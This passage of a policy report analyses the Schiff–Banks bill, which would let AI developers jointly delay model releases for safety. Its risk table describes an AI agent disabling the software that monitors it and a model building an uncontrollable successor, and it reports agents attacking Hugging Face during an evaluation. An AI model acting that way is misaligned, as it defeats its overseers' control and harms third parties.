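Limiting the delay to the United States would avoid some of this risk but defeat the delay's purpose, because an attacker could use a model released in Europe against an American power company. The developers should therefore explain the plan to the authorities in their main foreign markets before signing, and write the agreement so that a company can leave if one of those authorities orders it to.

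## Testing the Schiff–Banks bill clause by clause

Unlike any federal law in force, the Schiff–Banks bill mentions agreements to delay an AI model. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, call their nine-page bill the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Under it, rival developers could agree to withhold a model once they had written to the Justice Department, without waiting for approval. But if a customer sued, they would have to prove in court that they had acted for safety and not for profit.

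### The six risks

The bill applies only to a "covered artificial intelligence security risk," which means the potential for AI to do at least one of six things:

| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Fall into the hands of a hostile country, or come from one, in a way that significantly threatens national security | A Chinese state company distills an American model and uses it for espionage |
| Substantially help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon | A chatbot explains how to produce a nerve agent |
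| Disrupt critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health | An AI agent shuts down a power grid |
| Substantially weaken people's ability to monitor, control or shut down the AI | An agent disables the software that watches it |
| Improve itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the first four dangers | A model trains a successor that its developer cannot control |
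| Be open to unauthorized access that could lead to one of the other dangers or would benefit a hostile country | Hackers can copy a model's weights |

The hostile countries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

This list would fill several gaps in the 2015 Act, which protects computers and data. Developers could compare scores on a biological weapons test, share a jailbreak that produces poison recipes, and discuss how to stop Chinese companies from distilling their models. They would still have no exemption for discussions of a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, or of fast AI progress by itself. The exemption would cover Amodei's worry about AI systems that build their successors only if developers could connect it to a danger such as a weapon or a loss of control.

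The list is broader than it looks, however. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the Schiff–Banks bill sets no minimum for casualties or damage, and it leaves "offensive cyber weapon" undefined. Many models can help write malicious software, so developers could argue that almost any advanced model presents a covered risk.

### Sharing information and agreeing to delays

The first exemption allows companies and other organizations outside the federal government to exchange information or assistance about a covered risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one developer could lend engineers to another. The participants must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk, but they don't have to notify anyone.

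Developers may not use the Schiff–Banks exemption to fix prices, divide markets, monopolize, organize a boycott or exchange prices and costs. The 2015 Act also forbids exchanging customer lists and future competitive plans, which the bill does not list. There is good reason to leave them out, because a developer cannot warn rivals about an unreleased model without revealing something about its plans, and it may need to name a customer who is trying to build a weapon. But only the purpose test would stop it from sharing the names of its other customers.

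The second exemption covers companies that "coordinate or enter into agreements" to reduce covered risks by delaying or restricting the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. This would include the 90-day case, a cap on computing power and a release to trusted partners only. Agreements to do less testing can merit protection because tests can be dangerous. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation called ExploitGym, according to Holland & Knight. Developers might reasonably agree not to repeat such a test until they could better contain the agents.

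Under both exemptions, a company that receives information or assistance must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. In the 90-day case, a developer could tell its safety staff that a rival's model had failed but should keep the news from its sales department. A recipient that broke this rule would lose its exemption, but the company that had sent the warning in good faith would not.

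The bill takes its definition of antitrust laws from the 2015 Act, which includes state antitrust laws that are consistent with the federal ones. The sponsors added that laws are consistent "to the extent they do not conflict." That should stop most subscribers from avoiding the exemption by suing under state antitrust law, although a plaintiff might argue that a stricter state law does conflict and so still applies. The bill does not change the law on trade secrets, export controls or fiduciary duties, which Holland & Knight lists among the legal risks of a pacing agreement.

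### The 90-day case under the bill

Suppose the shared test measures whether a model can break into power companies' control systems. Before delaying any model, the three developers must send the head of the Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They could then begin the delay the same day.

It is less clear whether one notice would cover every model that fails over the following years. The developers would be safer sending a new one each time, because a general description of the test might not identify the "specific" risk of a particular model. They should also send the first notice before signing the agreement, because the agreement can itself violate the Sherman Act, even though the bill requires notice only before the delay.

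A model then fails, its developer withholds it, and subscribers sue. On the earlier assumptions, they claim $30 million, trebled to $90 million. The bill's protection for the developers is headed "Antitrust exemption," but it works as an affirmative defense, so each developer must prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing a covered risk.

The laboratory's report would be a good start. The developers could add records of the safety team's decision, the repairs engineers made during the delay, and the model's release soon afterwards. The subscribers would ask for the executives' emails and question the executives under oath. Honest developers would have a good chance of winning, but any evidence of a commercial motive could delay the result by years.

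If they lost, they would owe the full $90 million and the subscribers' legal fees. The research statute would limit a qualifying venture to single damages, but the Schiff–Banks bill has no such limit.

The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop the delay. The government would first have to show that the agreement violated antitrust law, which might not be difficult for a joint limit on output. The exemption would not prevent an injunction if the developers failed to prove their purpose, or if the government showed that the delay was reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall.

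For example, the government might argue that power companies needed the withheld model to find flaws that hackers were already exploiting. The developers could answer that they had given those companies early access. If the government won, the court could bar the developers from enforcing their agreement, but each could still decide alone to withhold its model. The ruling would not entitle subscribers to damages, because increased risk defeats the exemption only when the government sues for an injunction.

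### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose an executive at one developer wrote in an email that the delay would give the company's older model three more months without new competition. The email would not necessarily defeat the exemption, because the bill defines an exclusive purpose as one where no more than "an insubstantial part of the relevant action" serves other purposes. The executive could also have noticed that the delay would help the business without choosing it for that reason.

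This definition fits a delay badly, though, because one delay is hard to divide into parts that serve different purposes. The subscribers would argue that all 90 days served both safety and profit. Their case would be stronger if the engineers had fixed the model on day 60 and the company had withheld it for another 30 days, because those last 30 days would have had no obvious safety purpose. Developers who want the exemption should therefore agree to end each delay as soon as the danger is gone.

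The executive's email might not hurt the other two developers, because the bill requires each company to prove the purpose of its own actions. If they kept the exemption, the third developer could lose it and be liable for the entire $90 million, since antitrust defendants are jointly and severally liable. It might argue that it could not have conspired with two companies that had done nothing illegal, and the bill does not resolve this question.

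Suppose all three developers have good motives, but a smaller rival refuses to join their agreement. They persuade the main cloud providers not to rent computers to it until its models pass the test. This looks like a boycott, but the bill's ban on boycotts applies only to the sharing exemption. The exemption for delays covers agreements to limit the training of "artificial intelligence" and does not require the AI to belong to the companies making the agreement. The developers could claim they were limiting dangerous training by the rival for safety reasons. A court that reads exemptions narrowly might well reject this claim, but the rival could go bankrupt before the ruling.

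If the laboratory misread the test and the model could never have broken into a power company, the subscribers could argue that there was no covered risk to reduce. The developers would probably still win if they honestly believed the laboratory, since they have to prove their purpose and good faith, not that the danger was real. The government would also have trouble stopping the delay, because a pointless delay does not necessarily increase the risk.

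But the developers would have difficulty proving good faith if they kept withholding the model after learning of the mistake. If the laboratory corrected its report on day 20, the remaining 70 days would account for about $23 million of the subscribers' losses, or $70 million after trebling.

### The case for and against the drafting choices

The sponsors had a good reason not to apply the ban on boycotts to joint delays. A plaintiff could describe three developers that refuse to sell a model as boycotting their customers. The Supreme Court called it a boycott when the Washington lawyers jointly refused new cases. If the ban applied, it might leave very little of the exemption.

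The bill's bans on price fixing and market allocation apply to sharing but not to joint delays. Developers might argue that charging a high price for a dangerous model limits its "use," or that they reduced a risk by each serving different customers. The exclusive-purpose test would probably defeat these arguments, but an express ban would do so more quickly. Congress could apply both bans to joint delays without endangering an honest pause. It could also limit the delay exemption to the companies' own models, which would prevent most boycotts of outsiders, but a cloud provider might then hesitate to join an agreement that limits computing power.

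Letting developers act without approval is easier to defend, because a developer might find a serious danger a few days before a planned release. The notice also gives the Justice Department a chance to sue. But the department does not have to read the notice, so an agreement could stay in effect for years without any official examining it.

Secrecy makes this problem worse. Officials must withhold the notices and anything that would reveal their substance, and may use the notices only in the injunction cases the bill allows. Confidentiality keeps dangerous details from attackers and should lead developers to write more specific notices than they would if they expected the public to read them. But the bill does not provide for even a short public summary or a report to Congress.

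The restriction on use could also hurt the developers. If subscribers sued them, the developers would need to show that they had sent the notice on time, but the suit would not be one of the injunction cases. A judge would probably let them use their own notice, and Congress could remove any doubt by adding one sentence to the bill.

The bill has no expiry date, which spares developers the uncertainty of the 2015 Act's short extensions. But without an expiry date or a public report, nothing would regularly prompt Congress to review how developers had used the exemption.

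The bill also has no test that compares the benefit of a delay with its cost. Suppose a delay costs subscribers $30 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion attack by 0.01 percentage points. The expected benefit is only $100,000, but the developers could still meet the purpose test if they sincerely wanted to reduce that risk. The government could not defeat the exemption by showing that the delay's cost exceeded its benefit, because the risk would have gone down.

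Supporters could reply that courts are badly placed to weigh a small chance of disaster. After the engineers' case, a judge might also refuse to consider safety at all. A test of purpose avoids both problems, but it leaves customers to bear the harm from a well-meant mistake. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies were already worried about strengthening the largest developers.

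### The Latta and Senate amendments

Congress also received two shorter versions of the proposal as amendments. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered the first on June 18. Schiff and Banks filed the second, Senate amendment 6561, on July 13. The main differences are in the details:

| Term | Latta amendment | Senate amendment 6561 | Schiff–Banks bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies may do about delays | Exchange information or assistance to coordinate one | The same | Coordinate or agree on one |
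| Who receives notice | Attorney General and FTC | Attorney General | Head of the Antitrust Division |
| What must have an exclusive purpose | The use of the information or assistance | The information or assistance | The action itself |
| Self-improving AI | Must create a "reasonable" risk of another danger | The same | Must create a "substantial" risk |
| Threats to national economic security from infrastructure failures | Listed | Listed | Not listed |

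The bill clearly covers the agreement in the 90-day case, but it would require the developers to show a safety purpose for both the delay and what they told each other. Under the amendments, they could argue that they needed to show one only for what they told each other.

Latta's amendment gives officials more power to protect customers. Under the House text, the FTC, as well as the Attorney General, could seek an injunction. Either could use the unreasonable-conduct standard to challenge a delay that did little for safety and greatly harmed customers. The Schiff–Banks bill omits that standard, which gives developers more certainty.

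### The route through the defense bill

Both amendments would attach the exemption to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. Latta offered his to Rules Committee Print 119–33, the version of a bill prepared for debate in the House. His amendment does not name the bill, but it would add a section to the end of title XVII, subtitle B. Section 1706 of the House defense bill, H.R. 8800, would extend the 2015 Act, so Latta very probably meant to amend that bill.

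The House Rules Committee decides which amendments members may vote on. There appears to be no public report that the committee allowed a vote on Latta's amendment or that the House adopted it. Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, describes the final House vote in July as largely along party lines.

Schiff and Banks wanted to add the Senate amendment to S. 4784, the Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Record page *Senate Resolution 801* (2026). The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table," which kept it available for later without rejecting it. The next day, the vote to open debate on the bill fell ten short of the 60 needed, so senators never reached the amendment.

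Two months later, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, for Semafor, that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year. The headline's "sought to add" fits the official record better, because Schiff and Banks would have had little reason to file their amendment in July if the committee's bill already contained the exemption.

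Both accounts may be right if "secured" referred to the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill put together before debate. In July the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) posted a press report that this package would include three bills on China's access to AI chips. If the exemption was also in the package, its supporters could say they had secured it. The Senate had still not adopted the package or passed the defense bill. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with a version that only a Senate committee had approved.

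### The position in December 2026

By early December, the exemption had not become law, either on its own or as part of the defense bill. Its best chance before the new Congress was in the compromise House and Senate negotiators were trying to reach. Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction* reported in November that lawmakers still aimed to pass a final defense bill. The negotiators could include the exemption even though the Senate had never voted on amendment 6561, but they had harder problems to settle. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) identified total defense spending as the largest disagreement, followed by the prospect of renewed military action against Iran.

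Chip exports had also become a more urgent AI issue. According to Lau and colleagues, a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset strengthened the push for tighter controls. The House's Republican speaker and Democratic leader both supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill. Banks, one of the exemption's two sponsors, had been a main supporter of such restrictions since at least July, so he had another priority in the same negotiations.

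Whether developers need an exemption was also still disputed. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, opposed one and proposed a different structure for safety talks. On November 17, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether a coordinated slowdown required special protection or existing law was enough.

The midterm elections improved Schiff's position, because his party will control both chambers in January. But the new majority may prefer to regulate developers directly, which could reduce the need for the exemption. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for laws on frontier model safety, though it considers their scope and timing uncertain under a Republican president.

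Congress planned to adjourn before Christmas, according to Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026). If it adjourns without passing the exemption, the Schiff–Banks bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
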